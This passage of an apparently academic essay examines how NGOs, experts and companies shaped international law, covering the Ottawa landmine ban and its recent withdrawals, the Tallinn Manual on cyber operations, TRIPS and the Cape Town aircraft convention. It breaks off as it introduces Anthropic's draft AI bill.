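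Outsiders influenced the provision on victims more than any other provision. The Brussels declaration did not mention helping victims. An American NGO, the Landmine Survivors Network, promoted the subject at that conference, and the ICRC then asked for a clause on it when commenting on the third draft. The campaign persuaded delegates that survivors needed medical care and help returning to work and social life. UNIDIR's *Framework for a mine free world* (1999) calls the provision the first of its kind in an arms control treaty. The duty is still soft, since it applies only to states "in a position to do so", and delegates rejected a proposal to put help for victims among the treaty's core obligations. The clause also names NGOs and the Red Cross movement, which were already doing this work, as possible channels for the aid. This looks like a role they assigned themselves, though the clause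 reserves nothing for them.

Governments disagreed more about verification. Some wanted inspections like those in disarmament treaties, and Germany hosted a meeting on the options. Norway, Sweden and Switzerland thought detailed checks were unnecessary in a humanitarian treaty and likely to discourage states from joining. The ICRC suggested an independent body to investigate credible reports of mine use, but urged governments not to let the issue hold up the ban. It argued that states had mostly respected earlier bans on poison gas and expanding bullets without any inspections. Verification did not hold up the ban, as the ICRC had hoped, but the treaty did not include its independent body. Instead, members must report on their stockpiles and minefields, and they can collectively send a fact-finding mission to a member they suspect of breaking the treaty.

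Outsiders lost on other points. The campaign and Colombia wanted the treaty to bind rebel groups explicitly, but it binds only states, which must punish violations on their territory. The ICRC pressed for detailed rules on national enforcement, and Switzerland proposed that members must prosecute any of their nationals who used mines, but neither proposal succeeded. Maslen and Herby suspect that too many of the negotiators had a background in disarmament rather than humanitarian law.

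### The exceptions the United States wanted

The United States came to Oslo demanding to keep mines in Korea, where a UN command had signed the 1953 armistice. It also wanted to exempt anti-personnel mines packaged with other munitions in mixed systems, let states delay their obligations for nine years, and make withdrawal easier. Another proposal would have exempted members from destroying mines on their territory that belonged to someone else, such as American mines stored in an allied country.

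Delegates discussed the Korean exception at length and then refused it. They also considered a transition period open to every state, but dropped the idea when the United States indicated that it wouldn't be enough. The American delegation asked for an extra 24 hours to find support but failed to find it. Delegates adopted the treaty on 18 September without the exceptions.

The voting rule helps explain this, because the United States could not block the text as it could have in Geneva. Most states present also preferred a treaty without the United States to one with exceptions. Another government had asked to be allowed to use mines in "exceptional circumstances" of national security, and other delegations thought any such exception would undermine the whole treaty. An exception for Korea would have made that request harder to refuse.

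The campaign, whose slogan was "no exceptions, no reservations, no loopholes", made concessions embarrassing. Princess Diana, the best-known supporter of a ban, had died the day before the conference opened, and her death brought enormous press attention. The effects of the campaign and the press attention are difficult to separate. However, the ban on reservations was in Austria's first draft and survived several attempts to weaken it, so governments had intended a strict treaty from the start.

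### What participants' accounts can show

Insiders wrote much of this history. Maslen, Herby, Dörmann and Maresca all worked for the ICRC. Hill relies heavily on a chapter by Williams and another campaign leader, Stephen Goose. Rutherford co-founded the Landmine Survivors Network. All of them had reasons to think outsiders mattered.

Participants' accounts are most reliable on who proposed what, especially where an author reports a defeat. Maslen and Herby cite numbered conference documents and list several ICRC proposals that failed, which makes their claims of success easier to believe. Insiders' accounts are less reliable on why governments agreed, because insiders rarely saw the instructions that delegates received from home. If a government changed its position a few days after a campaigner lobbied its delegate, the campaigner would naturally credit the lobbying.

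The accounts also disagree on simple facts. Hill counts 85 states at the Oslo negotiations, while Dörmann and Maresca count 91. Brem and Rutherford say African governments unanimously called for a ban at a conference in May 1997, but Hill reports that Egypt would not back the Ottawa process. Hill also names the ICRC among the campaign's founders, although the ICRC ran a separate campaign. These discrepancies don't change the overall account, but they are a reason to check larger claims against government archives, as van Dijk did for the Geneva Conventions.

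### Anderson's charge

Axworthy said that NGOs were now "part of the way decisions have to be made" and described them as a voice for the people's demands. Many lawyers and diplomats agreed that the treaty had made international law more democratic. Anderson (2000) rejected that view in *The Ottawa Convention Banning Landmines*. He knew the movement well because he had directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch, which helped found the campaign.

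Anderson charges that NGOs and officials lent each other a legitimacy that neither had from voters. Officials could cite the NGOs as proof that the treaty came from ordinary people, and the NGOs could cite their role in the negotiations as proof that they spoke for the world. He doubts that an "international civil society" exists in any democratic sense, or that democracy is possible at the global level. In his view, democracy exists only in local institutions, and the Ottawa process strengthened an international elite at their expense.

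There is some evidence for this. All six founders came from four rich countries, although most of the victims lived elsewhere. The ICRC used advertisements to try to create public demand, which is different from the public making demands of its own. Beier, another critic, argues that the campaign gained much of its legitimacy from the idea that it expressed global civil society, and that this idea may have been less well founded than it seemed.

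Hill comes closest to replying directly to Anderson. She argues that NGOs worked in coalitions with governments, where they gathered information, took risks and put pressure on reluctant states in ways that diplomats could not. This is a good case that NGOs were useful, but it doesn't answer Anderson's question of who chose them, which becomes more pressing if they helped to make the law, as Hill concludes.

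A better reply is that only states voted, and each had to ratify the treaty under its own constitution. Voters in a democracy could punish a government that signed a bad treaty. The diplomats at both the Conference on Disarmament and Oslo were unelected, so the older procedure was hardly more democratic. Many African governments also supported the ban, which makes it hard to dismiss as a project of rich countries.

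Anderson argues persuasively that the claims of democracy were overstated. His argument is weaker as a criticism of the treaty itself, because an unelected expert can be right about the effects of a mine, and a government can accept the expert's advice without pretending that it came from the people.

### Members, mines and casualties

In November 2026 the treaty bound 162 states, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), up from 141 in early 2004. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga had recently joined. The United States, Russia, China and India have never joined. By the campaign's count, members had destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines by 2023, which is probably the treaty's clearest success. Clearing land is slower. In 2025, clearance teams worldwide destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines and cleared 163 square kilometres, according to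 MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). Croatia did not declare itself mine-free until February 2026, long after its first ten-year deadline, so the ICRC's idea of extensions was realistic.

The campaign's yearly report, Landmine Monitor, counted 6,279 people killed or injured in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025, the highest total since 2020. At least 1,955 of those counted in 2025 died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). Civilians made up about 84 per cent.

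These totals are a poor measure of the ban. They include people hurt by unexploded shells and cluster bombs, according to The Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026), and a mine can kill decades after a soldier lays it. Just over half of the casualties in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty. In Syria the number rose by more than 50 per cent, largely because people were going home after the war. But most of the countries with recorded casualties have joined.

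Use of new mines is a better test. Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition found that government forces in Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran had used them, though of these countries only Ukraine is a member of the treaty. The report also found new use by armed groups in more than ten countries, including Colombia, which had wanted the treaty to bind such groups.

Governments rely on these reports partly because they gave themselves only weak means of verification. The campaign set up its monitoring after the negotiations, and the treaty's text gives that monitoring no role. The campaign has published evidence of violations by Ukraine, even though an organisation that pressed for a treaty might hesitate to report that members are breaking it. Many of the treaty's strongest supporters are helping to defend Ukraine.

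### The withdrawals and Ukraine's suspension

No state had left the treaty before 2025. That year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal, citing the security situation in their region. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025 and the other two in early 2026. All five countries are next to or near Russia, which has used mines widely in Ukraine. They had joined the treaty between 2003 and 2012, when a Russian attack seemed less likely.

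Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the clause agreed at Oslo a withdrawal has no effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not provide for. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) calls the suspension unlawful and Ukraine's use of mines a grave breach. Members promise never to use mines "under any circumstances", and war is the main circumstance in which a state would want to use them. This would weaken an argument by Ukraine that general treaty law allows suspension after a fundamental change of circumstances.

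Critics of the Ottawa process can cite these events as proof that a weapons treaty needs the major military powers. Russia's absence clearly mattered, since its neighbours had given up a weapon that it kept. The absence of the United States mattered too, since it helped Ukraine, a treaty member, to break its promise. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) reports that the United States decided in November 2024 to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and that mine survivors joined a protest against the decision at that month's conference to review the treaty.

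It doesn't follow that the delegates at Oslo should have accepted the American exceptions. These dealt with Korea and with American weapons, and nothing suggests that they would have brought Russia in. Waiting for Russia in a forum that required consensus would probably have meant no ban at all, and tens of millions of mines might still be in warehouses. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, so a dangerous neighbour does not make withdrawal inevitable.

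A more serious criticism is that the treaty has no security exception. If members had been allowed to use mines in a national emergency, Finland and Poland might have stayed, kept reporting on their stockpiles and accepted the duty to clear mines afterwards. But the exception would also have let them, and every other member that declared an emergency, keep and lay mines. The ICRC had removed the reciprocity condition from its 1948 civil war clause to close a similar loophole.

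Stronger verification would hardly have helped, because the five states announced their decisions openly and nobody doubts that Russia uses mines. The withdrawal clause probably had more effect. Governments negotiated it at length, and some wanted to stop members from leaving just when the ban was most needed. The clause has kept Ukraine legally bound, though Ukraine has still used mines. It also gives a country that fears invasion a reason to leave early, because the country must give six months' notice and cannot leave once fighting starts.

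## How states reacted to a scholars' text: the Tallinn Manual

In 2007, hostile cyber operations, mostly from Russian territory, hit Estonia, a NATO member. Government lawyers could not say whether this was an unlawful use of force or whether it gave NATO a right of self-defence. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024) describes two attempts to work out the law. At the United Nations, groups of government-appointed experts could reach conclusions only by consensus, so they did little more than confirm that certain rules applied. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, Estonia's capital, invited a group of lawyers to write the rules down themselves.

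The first edition of their *Tallinn Manual* appeared in 2013 and dealt mainly with war. The second, in 2017, added the law that applies in peacetime. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, directed the project, so his 2024 article is partly an account of his own work. NATO accredits the centre, but according to CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* web page, the book represents only its authors' views, not those of NATO or any state. The University of Reading has announced a third edition, again with Schmitt as director, but there is no sign that it had appeared by late 2026.

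### Rules that every expert had to accept

The manual consists of short numbered rules, each with a commentary. CESCUBE's *Revisiting Tallinn Manual 2.0 and Cyber Governance* explains that the experts had to agree on every rule unanimously because the rules were to state the law as it was, not as it ought to be. They recorded their disagreements in the commentary. Under Rule 32 of the second edition, for example, peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, but the method used may. The Cipher Brief's *A Reference for Cyber Operations* notes that the experts disagreed about some of the methods.

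Unanimity is easier to reach when someone has chosen the group's members. Almost all the lawyers who wrote the first edition came from Western countries. The ICRC, NATO and US Cyber Command sent observers, who could join the discussion but not block a rule. For the second edition, the centre also invited lawyers from countries such as China, Japan and Thailand. The Dutch foreign ministry organised meetings where more than 50 states and international organisations could comment on the drafts. These comments were informal, and the experts could ignore them.

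The same ministry helped organise the second edition's European launch in The Hague, according to Defense Daily. Two years later, the Dutch government endorsed one of the manual's most disputed rules. The consultation may have persuaded the government, or the government may have hosted it because it already liked the project.

### Where the experts followed the UN Charter

States have received the manual's rule on the use of force more favorably than any of its other rules. The first group of experts mirrored the wording of Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which prohibits the threat or use of force between states. They concluded that the prohibition covered cyber operations, partly because the International Court of Justice had stated in 1996 that it applies whatever weapon a state uses. UN expert groups reached the same conclusion in 2013, 2015 and 2021, and Schmitt and Pakkam report that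 no state has expressed a contrary view.

The Tallinn Manual probably deserves little credit for states accepting that the UN Charter applies to cyber operations. The Charter already bound the UN's members, so they were almost certain to accept this. The manual may have had more influence on the harder question of when a cyber operation counts as force. It proposed looking at the operation's consequences, and every state that has addressed the question, including Germany and the Netherlands, has done the same. But this was also the obvious approach, because an exploding power station does the same damage whether the cause is a bomb or malicious code.

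### Sovereignty as a rule or a principle

States broadly accept that each has supreme authority over its own territory and should respect that of others. They disagree about whether this sovereignty is itself a binding rule that a cyber operation can break, or only a principle behind more specific rules, such as the bans on force and on coercive intervention in another state's affairs.

The difference matters for operations that involve neither force nor coercion. CCDCOE's *Scenario 01*, part of an online toolkit for lawyers, describes one state interfering in another's election. If its hackers change the vote count, this is probably a prohibited intervention, because it takes away the voters' free choice, and so it is unlawful on either view. If they only take the electoral commission's website offline, they may have violated sovereignty, but it is harder to show that they coerced anyone.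 If sovereignty is only a principle, the victim may then have no legal complaint, and therefore no right to take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful but that a state may use to make another state stop breaking the law.

The experts decided that sovereignty was a rule, and Rule 4 of the second edition forbids a state to conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. The rule doesn't define a violation, so the commentary supplies two tests. The first is how far the operation infringed the target's territorial integrity. The second is whether it interfered with, or took over, a function that belongs to government, such as taxation or law enforcement. The experts agreed that an operation was a violation if it made someone repair or replace physical equipment, but they could not agree on milder effects, such as deleted data. As with Common Article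 3 of the Geneva Conventions, vague wording made agreement easier.

The British government rejected the rule in May 2018. Jeremy Wright, the attorney general, accepted in a speech that sovereignty was a fundamental principle, but he did not think it created a separate rule for cyber operations under current law. The US Defense Department's chief lawyer took a similar view in March 2020, finding too little consistent state practice to show that international law generally prohibits cyber operations in other countries when they involve neither force nor intervention. The department's strategy was to "defend forward" by disrupting hostile activity at its source, which would often mean working inside foreign networks. Both governments therefore had a practical reason to resist the rule.

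### Where states stand in 2026

By October 2026, 37 states had published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace (Khotcholava 2026, *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*). The count was 32 when Thailand published its position in July 2025 (UNIDIR, *Further building common understandings on international law and cyberspace*). Some of these positions mention sovereignty without settling whether it is a rule.

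The table combines the national positions that CCDCOE quotes with the speeches listed in *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a study of the UN talks held from 2021 to 2025. The first row is a minimum, and some of its states may have given their view only in debate.

| View of sovereignty in cyberspace | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A binding rule that a cyber operation can break | Austria, Brazil, Canada, China, Costa Rica, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Switzerland, Thailand, Viet Nam | 22 |
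| Only a principle | United Kingdom | 1 |
| Close to the British view in 2020, less clear since | United States | 1 |
| Undecided when it last addressed the question in detail, in 2020 | Israel | 1 |

Iran and Sweden probably also belong in the first row. The African Union, which has 55 members, adopted a common position in January 2024 that treats respect for territorial sovereignty as a binding rule in cyberspace. Counting all its members would raise the total from 22 to 76.

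Most NATO allies also treat sovereignty as a rule. Britain is the exception, with some support from the United States. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* reports on a survey by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, which found that 17 of the 32 allies had their own positions by early 2026.

Reports from the UN talks required consensus, so even a large majority of states could not settle the debate over sovereignty there. Israel urged caution about using the talks to resolve it, and the final report in 2025 recorded only that states had expressed diverse views.

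### The same rule with different thresholds

A state can accept that sovereignty is a rule without accepting the experts' account of what violates it. CCDCOE lists only Canada, Germany and the Netherlands as expressly endorsing the manual's view of a violation. The Czech Republic, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland follow it to some extent. Norway's position that a state "must not conduct cyber operations that violate another State's sovereignty" repeats the manual's Rule 4 almost word for word.

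States can also change a rule slightly when they endorse it. The Dutch government joined the manual's two tests with "and", so read literally, an operation would have to both infringe territory and interfere with government functions to break the rule. Canada joined them with "or", which makes either sufficient. The Dutch wording was probably careless, but negotiators at a diplomatic conference would have had to choose between the two words.

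Other governments want a stricter rule than the experts could agree on. France regards any cyberattack by a state on French systems as a breach of its sovereignty, and China counts unauthorised penetration of another state's networks as a breach too. The African Union considers any unauthorised access by a state unlawful, even if it does no harm. It argues that requiring a minimum level of harm would favour the most powerful states, because technical capabilities are so unequal. But Canada thinks an operation is probably not a violation if the victim only has to restart a computer or reinstall its operating system.

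Austria, the African Union and Canada all count as supporters of the view that sovereignty is a rule of international law, but they differ on what breaches it. Austria gives the example of a government that hacks a foreign ministry to read its messages, forcing the ministry to shut down its network to clean it. The African Union would consider the initial access unlawful, whereas Canada does not regard spying in itself as a breach.

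The experts may therefore have influenced which legal questions states addressed more than the answers they gave. *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace* credits the two Tallinn projects with driving states to consider and develop the law. Most of the positions did appear after the second edition, which is consistent with that claim. But governments also had other reasons to publish, since cyberattacks were becoming more damaging and successive UN reports encouraged states to share their views.

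### What governments did after attacks

A government can easily endorse a principle without following it, so its conduct after an attack may be a better test. To judge whether states accepted the manual's rules in practice, Efrony and Shany (2018), in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, studied eleven cyber operations that took place after the first edition came out in 2013. The cases included the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the 2016 theft of emails from the US Democratic Party and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack.

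Efrony and Shany concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the manual's rules. Some governments were much more interested than others in making the law certain. Governments generally treated international law as optional and combined legal responses with non-legal ones. However, Efrony and Shany expected that a growing need to respond jointly to attacks might make states look more favourably on the manual.

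The Democratic Party case shows why a state's conduct is hard to interpret. The United States imposed sanctions and expelled 35 Russian diplomats in response. A state may expel diplomats whether or not their government has broken the law, so the expulsions are almost no evidence of whether the United States accepted Rule 4.

The study is also limited because its eleven publicly known operations cannot represent the many that stay secret, and because most governments had not yet published a position in 2018. The positions published since then suggest that governments have become more interested in legal certainty, as Efrony and Shany thought they might. It is unclear whether these positions change conduct, and even their legal status is uncertain. Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions* describes a study's recommendation that governments clarify the legal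 value of their positions.

### What silence can prove

Many governments do not mention international law after an attack. Sivakumaran worried that lawyers take states' silence about expert texts as agreement. The US Defense Department's lawyer took nearly the opposite view in 2020. He argued that nobody could conclude that states agreed on a ban, because many had said nothing in public about well-known intrusions.

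A government that stays silent about an intrusion may think it was lawful, but it may also not know who was responsible, not want to reveal how it found out, or want to do the same to someone else. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on customary law, a failure to react can count as evidence of a legal view only if the state was able to react and the circumstances called for it. With covert operations, outsiders often can't tell whether either condition was met.

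The answer depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Under the American argument, cyber operations are lawful until state practice establishes a ban, so states' silence counts against a sovereignty rule. Brazil argues that sovereignty is already a binding rule everywhere, and that there is too little state practice to create an exception for cyberspace. Brazil's argument seems stronger on the general rule, because the International Court of Justice found in 1986 that the United States had violated Nicaragua's sovereignty by flying over its territory. It is less help in deciding which remote intrusions resemble an overflight, and states still disagree about that.

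If governments rarely cite the Tallinn Manual's rules even when they are the victims of cyber operations, that suggests they do not find the rules very useful in a crisis.

### Whose law, and who asked for it

Critics have called the manual a Western text, which is understandable given its host, director and first group of authors. The wider invitations for the second edition only partly answered this criticism, because a Chinese professor does not speak for China. The published positions are also limited in whom they represent. Khotcholava counts 37 states, fewer than a fifth of the UN's members, although the African Union and the European Union have also issued collective statements.

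Rule 4 is nevertheless poor evidence that Western governments captured the drafting. Experts who wanted to please the American and British militaries would have left sovereignty as a principle, which gives skilled hackers the most freedom. The manual's experts made it a binding rule, which both governments resisted and China supports in a stricter form. Rule 32, on espionage, suits the large intelligence powers better, but it may describe the law accurately, since states have always spied on each other.

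*On the Politics and Ideologies of the Sovereignty Discourse in Cyberspace* contrasts two camps that both challenge the emerging legal consensus, with the United States and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance on one side and China, Russia and Iran on the other. This division does not fully fit the dispute over Rule 4, because Canada and New Zealand belong to the Five Eyes and accept sovereignty as a rule.

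The decision to restate existing law was a more basic political choice. In the UN talks, Russia, Iran, Cuba and others argued that existing law has gaps which only a new treaty can fill, and Russia circulated a proposal for one. China and Cuba also warned that applying the law of war to cyberspace would encourage its militarisation. Several states replied that this law exists to protect civilians and does not make war legitimate. The experts did not openly take a side, but they found so many rules in existing law that their book helps those who consider a new treaty unnecessary. None of the published NATO positions calls for one.

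Critics also object that the experts filled gaps that states had left open, perhaps on purpose. A UN expert group ended in 2017 without consensus, partly because its members disagreed about how international law applied. The manual's second edition, published that year, answered many of the same questions. Boer, in *Lex Lata Comes with a Date*, challenges the habit of referring to the "Tallinn Rules" as if they were simply the law. She quotes a description of the drafters' aim as establishing what the law was in June 2012, and even an accurate account of that can go out of date.

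The manual's defenders give two replies that are hard to reconcile. Schmitt and Pakkam stress that only states can make international law or interpret it authoritatively, so the experts have not taken that power from them. The Lieber Institute's *Noteworthy Releases of International Cyber Law Positions* (2020) likewise accepts that only states can resolve the grey areas. Mačák argues more boldly, in *On the Shelf, but Close at Hand*, that cyberspace remains underregulated partly because of states' own strategic dilemma, and that non-state initiatives therefore have a critical role in developing the law.

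Mačák's defence is more realistic, because it is hard to believe that such detailed work on unsettled questions only describes the law. But it also makes Anderson's question about the landmine campaigners relevant. If the experts help develop the law, it matters that a centre funded by a group of mostly NATO governments chose them.

The centre, CCDCOE, has since become involved in how states respond. It helps run the toolkit that records national positions, and it worked with the University of Exeter and the Estonian and Japanese foreign ministries to produce the *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities*, a practical guide for governments. A ministry with few lawyers may find this useful. But if that ministry then publishes a position that resembles the manual, an outsider can't easily tell whether it reached that view independently. Schmitt and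 Pakkam's observation that states tend to rely on the experts' work is therefore weaker evidence of the manual's quality than it first appears. The African Union's position is a counterexample to this reliance, since it rejects any minimum level of harm.

### A text that no government could amend

When Britain and France objected to the draft civil war clause of the Geneva Conventions in 1949, the diplomatic conference rewrote it. The Tallinn Manual is not a treaty, so governments cannot amend its rules, attach reservations to them or withdraw from them. When Jeremy Wright, Britain's attorney general, disagreed with Rule 4, on sovereignty, in 2018, he could only give a speech, and the rule still reads as the experts wrote it.

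The experts kept control of the Tallinn Manual's text because they gave up any power to bind states, so a government can disagree with the manual without breaking a promise. Like the ICRC's *Commentary* on the Geneva Conventions, the manual gains authority only when governments, courts and military lawyers choose to use it, and they can take the parts they like. The experts don't control the versions of its rules that governments put in their own positions.

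The third edition will show how much that control matters. Schmitt said a revision was needed partly because states were now taking their own positions. If the experts change Rule 4 or its commentary to match those positions, governments will in effect have amended the text without a conference. If the experts keep wording that many governments disagree with, they will find it harder to present it as existing law.

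## Texts drafted by companies and trade groups

The Red Cross, IUCN and the Tallinn experts could gain standing, work or influence from the rules they wrote, but they sold nothing that those rules would make more valuable. Their cases are therefore weak evidence about drafters who stand to profit. Drug and software companies helped shape the main treaty on intellectual property, and aircraft makers helped write a treaty on aircraft finance. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, drafted a bill to regulate companies like itself.

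### Drug and software companies: the TRIPS agreement

The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) sets minimum standards for patents, copyrights and trademarks. Governments signed it in 1994, and it binds every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Earlier treaties left countries much more freedom. The Paris Convention of 1883 required members to treat foreign inventors like their own, but let each country decide which inventions to patent and for how long. Many countries refused to patent medicines so that prices would stay low.

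In *Private Power, Public Law*, Sell (2003) traces the change to the Intellectual Property Committee, a group of twelve chief executives of American companies. In 1986 the companies included Pfizer, Merck, IBM, Monsanto and CBS. The committee and the main business federations of Japan and Europe wrote a proposal based on industrialised countries' existing laws, and in 1988 they gave it to the secretariat of the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO.

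Sell finds that TRIPS closely matches what the executives wanted. Jacques Gorlin, who advised the committee, estimated that it got 95 per cent of what it wanted. TRIPS requires members to grant 20-year patents in nearly every field of technology, including medicines, and to protect software by copyright. If a country loses a dispute and still doesn't comply, the winner can retaliate against its exports of unrelated goods.

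Gorlin had a reason to boast, and American and European negotiators will naturally like a proposal that copies their own laws. But Sell's history suggests that the companies also shaped what their governments wanted. Until about 1982, the United States enforced intellectual property rather laxly even at home. The companies persuaded officials that foreign copying was a trade problem and then offered a worked-out solution. In the earlier numerical example, this amounts to moving the most powerful state's ideal before negotiations begin.

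The companies and trade groups did not draft the text during the negotiations. GATT's *Meeting of Negotiating Group of 2, 4 and 5 April 1990* (1990) records that the European Communities submitted a draft agreement, while Australia, Hong Kong, New Zealand and the Nordic countries submitted a paper on how much time countries should get to comply. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, a later draft named after the group's chairman still left the number of years blank. GATT's director-general eventually compiled the compromise text.

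Governments changed the companies' plan mostly by adding delays and exceptions. Developing countries had until 2000 to comply, and until 2005 to introduce patents on medicines if they had none. The poorest countries got more time, and WTO members have since extended their deadline. NPTEL's *Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights*, an Indian university lecture, notes that Europe won protection for the names of its wines and spirits. Developing countries gave up most of their main demands, but they kept the right to refuse patents on plants and animals.

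### Why poorer countries signed

Most developing countries buy far more patented technology than they sell, so they had little to gain from stronger patents. According to Sell, they agreed to TRIPS anyway because they did not fully realise what it would do, because rich countries promised to buy more of their farm goods and textiles, and because the United States put heavy economic pressure on them.

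American trade pressure changed what countries could expect without a treaty, as the 1969 American law on endangered species had done before CITES. Amendments to American trade law in 1984 and 1988 let the United States threaten sanctions against countries whose patent rules it considered too weak. When Chile proposed a new patent law in 1990, the American drug makers' association rejected it as inadequate. The association had wanted 25 years of protection for medicines but said it was satisfied when Chile offered 15. A country that refused TRIPS could expect to face such demands alone.

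The Corner House's *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?*, a critical briefing paper, calls the companies' principles the "blueprint for TRIPS" and argues that American trade power crushed the resistance. That power may not be the whole explanation. Pfizer also helped lead a campaign for strong rules on foreign investment in the same round of trade talks, with American power and company money again available, but the resulting agreement disappointed its business supporters. Sell thinks the intellectual property campaign did better partly because a small committee bypassed the usual trade associations and produced concrete proposals.

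### Who gained and who paid

Sell cites the economist Dani Rodrik's judgement that TRIPS would, in the short term, transfer significant wealth from consumers and firms in developing countries to firms in industrialised ones. The World Bank estimated in 2001 that full application of TRIPS would bring American patent holders about $19 billion a year. Neither estimate includes the value of any inventions that stronger patents might encourage.

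Those inventions are the best argument for the treaty. A medicine can cost a great deal to develop and very little to copy, so a company that expects immediate copies may not develop it. The companies also understood patents and copying better than most trade diplomats did. But they were experts in what owners needed, and Sell found virtually no empirical support for the official claim that TRIPS would promote development worldwide. Some of the economists and lawyers she cites doubted that even the United States would gain overall.

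A drug industry executive who had been general counsel at the US trade office acknowledged the imbalance, writing that TRIPS protects innovators but "does not include a bill of rights for users of innovation". Her move from the trade office to the drug industry is also the kind of social tie that Kwak thought could produce cultural capture.

Governments later corrected part of the imbalance. In 2001, during the AIDS epidemic, WTO members declared that each country could decide what counted as a health emergency that justified making a patented medicine without the owner's consent. Countries with no drug factories needed a further rule to import such medicines. The amendment that made this rule permanent took effect only in 2017, and patients suffered most from the delay.

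### Aircraft makers: the Cape Town Convention

Airlines usually lease their aircraft or borrow to buy them. Lenders and lessors want to recover the aircraft if the airline stops paying, but it may be in a country whose courts are slow or don't recognise their claim. The Cape Town Convention of 2001 creates a type of claim that all its members recognise and an international registry for such claims. A claim registered earlier normally takes priority over a later one. A separate Aircraft Protocol applies these rules to aircraft and prevails if it conflicts with the convention.

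According to the *Documentary History of the Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment* (2020), the Canadian government first proposed the convention's subject in 1988 to UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome that works on harmonising private law. Ronald Cuming, a Canadian law professor, wrote the first study in 1989.

The Aviation Working Group formed in 1994 around Boeing and Airbus, with engine makers, leasing companies and banks as members. At UNIDROIT's invitation, it worked on an early draft of the protocol with IATA (the airlines' association) and ICAO (the UN aviation agency). The invitation gave the companies a kind of mandate, as the ICRC had. The airlines that might lose their aircraft also took part in the drafting, whereas no comparable group represented patients in the 1988 work on TRIPS. In the report of the first joint session of government experts,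 UNIDROIT and ICAO thanked the private sector for its help, naming the Aviation Working Group first.

The companies' knowledge shows in the treaty's specific limits. CITES set no threshold for "threatened with extinction", but the *Protocol to the Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment* (2001) covers only jet engines with at least 1,750 pounds of thrust, and aircraft certified to carry at least eight people or more than 2,750 kilograms of goods. These limits include commercial aircraft and exclude most small private ones.

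The clause that matters most to lenders applies when an airline becomes insolvent. Under its stricter version, called Alternative A, the airline's administrator has a fixed period, often 60 days, to make up the missed payments and promise future ones. Otherwise, the lender gets the aircraft, and a court can't postpone the handover. American bankruptcy law already had a similar rule, so Boeing's lenders knew how it worked.

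### What governments added to the aircraft rules

Governments reworked the drafts in three joint sessions in 1999 and 2000. At the second session, separate working groups reported on insolvency and on which courts would have jurisdiction. The session also set up a group that met in South Africa that December and wrote UNIDROIT and ICAO's *Public International Law Working Group* (2000). The companies remained influential. When the drafting group needed specific proposals on military, customs and police aircraft, it expected a paper from the Aviation Working Group. The final protocol excludes those aircraft.

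UNIDROIT and ICAO's *Draft Protocol to the [UNIDROIT] Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment* (2001) then went to a three-week diplomatic conference in Cape Town. In the adopted texts, many of the rules that lenders care about are optional. A state can choose Alternative A, a softer Alternative B that gives its courts more say, or neither. It can require lenders to get court permission before repossessing an aircraft. It can also protect other claims, such as unpaid wages, and let airports detain an aircraft over unpaid charges.

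A state may still have to change its own laws to join. New Zealand's *Civil Aviation (Cape Town Convention and Other Matters) Amendment Bill* changed laws on aviation, secured lending, companies and insolvency so that the country could accede. The protocol entered into force in 2006, and more than 80 states have now joined it.

The main argument for the treaty is that it makes finance cheaper. The economists Anthony Saunders and Ingo Walter forecast in 1998 that it could bring gains of several billion dollars a year. Some of the savings are easy to observe. In 2003 the US Export-Import Bank, which finances purchases of American goods, cut a fee on aircraft loans from 3 to 2 per cent for airlines in countries that had ratified and implemented the treaty. On a $100 million loan, this saves $1 million.

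A public bank offered the discount partly to reward countries for joining the treaty, so the discount doesn't prove that the treaty reduced lenders' losses. The main governments that finance aircraft exports later agreed on a similar discount, available only to countries that choose Alternative A and make certain other declarations. A government may legally refuse the lenders' preferred rule, but its airlines then pay more to borrow.

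The cost falls mainly on people with other claims against a failing airline. India joined the treaty in 2008 but had not fully written it into domestic law when the airline Go First filed for insolvency in May 2023. A tribunal froze claims against Go First, which stopped lessors from taking back their aircraft. That October, India exempted aircraft from such freezes. Foreign lessors may now charge Indian airlines less, but an airline in trouble has less time to rescue itself, and if it fails, fewer assets are left to pay its workers and ticket holders.

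The Aircraft Protocol still seems a better example of useful expertise than TRIPS. The companies profit from it only if airlines keep borrowing, and airlines can share the gain. States could also join the treaty without accepting its most contentious clause.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's text is a bill for the US Congress, not a treaty, so no other state would negotiate or ratify it. It is still the clearest recent example of an AI company writing legal rules for its own industry.

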